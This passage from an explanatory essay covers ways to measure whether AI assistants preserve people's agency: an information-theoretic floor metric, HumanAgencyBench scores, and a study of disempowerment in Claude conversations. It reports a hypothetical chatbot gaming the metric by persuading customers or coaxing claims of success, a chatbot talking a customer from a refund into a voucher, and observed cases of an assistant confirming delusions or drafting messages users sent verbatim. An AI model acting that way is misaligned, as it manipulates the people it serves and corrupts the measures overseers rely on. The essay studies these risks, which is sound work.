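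If nobody ever succeeds but visits still satisfy two other purposes on average, the floor rises again to 0.19 bits, because one can also infer what people wanted from reliable failure, as with the rewired drinks machine. Anyone who uses the floor to monitor a system therefore has to check that P is above K/N. The floor can also be zero when everybody succeeds. In the shop that gives every customer both milk and bread, P and K/N are both 1 because the customers' goals make no difference to what they get.

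Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the floor should be used to monitor a system, not to train it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. If the bank's chatbot were rewarded based on the floor, it could learn to persuade customers to pursue whatever it finds easiest to provide, or to get them to say that they had succeeded. The floor would then rise even if customers had less control than before.

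Persuasion can distort the statistics even without such a reward. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot for a refund, and it talks him into accepting a voucher. If we record his goal at the start, the conversation is a failure, but if we ask him at the end, he may say he got what he wanted. The mathematics assumes that his goal is fixed. Recording goals before the conversation would therefore make the floor more useful for detecting manipulation, though it would also count the conversation as a failure if the chatbot had given him a good reason to change his mind.

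### Judging the conversation instead

Another approach is to read what an AI assistant writes and judge whether it supports the person's agency. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. They tested 20 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six kinds of behaviour that they think support it. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model then read each reply and deducted points for faults on a list. The average scores across the 20 models were:

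| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 12.8% |
| Accept the user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correct a false statement | 30.7% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Help a student learn without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Refuse to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 37.2% |

In the test of unusual values, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and the assistant lost points for steering them towards money. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest on this test, at 23.3%. A single average would have hidden this difference.

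This method can distinguish the teacher from the swindler by what they say, without calculating any probabilities. But the scores depend on debatable judgements about what supports agency. For example, some users know their question is vague and would rather have a quick answer than be asked to clarify it. In the test of important decisions, users explicitly ask the assistant to decide for them, and some people would say that respecting this request supports their agency. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their six tests build in many such assumptions.

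In addition, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, so people differ a lot in how they apply the same list of faults. The benchmark also covers only single replies to imaginary users, so it can't show whether anybody's choices changed.

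In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They stress that this definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, which makes it almost the opposite of empowerment. Someone who lets an AI system write a public comment that misrepresents her views is disempowered, even though she could have written her own.

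For the same reason, they don't count every lost skill. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by their definition, because he still sees the world accurately and acts on his values. Measuring his capability with the GPS switched off would show a loss.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion, passed moral judgement on someone's partner, or wrote messages that the user seemed ready to send word for word. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

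They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant is preserving people's control, though some of these users may have wanted someone else to decide. Such conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

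The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because they include only people who revealed the harm in the same conversation. Most people who had acted on distorted beliefs still seemed to hold them and expressed no regret.
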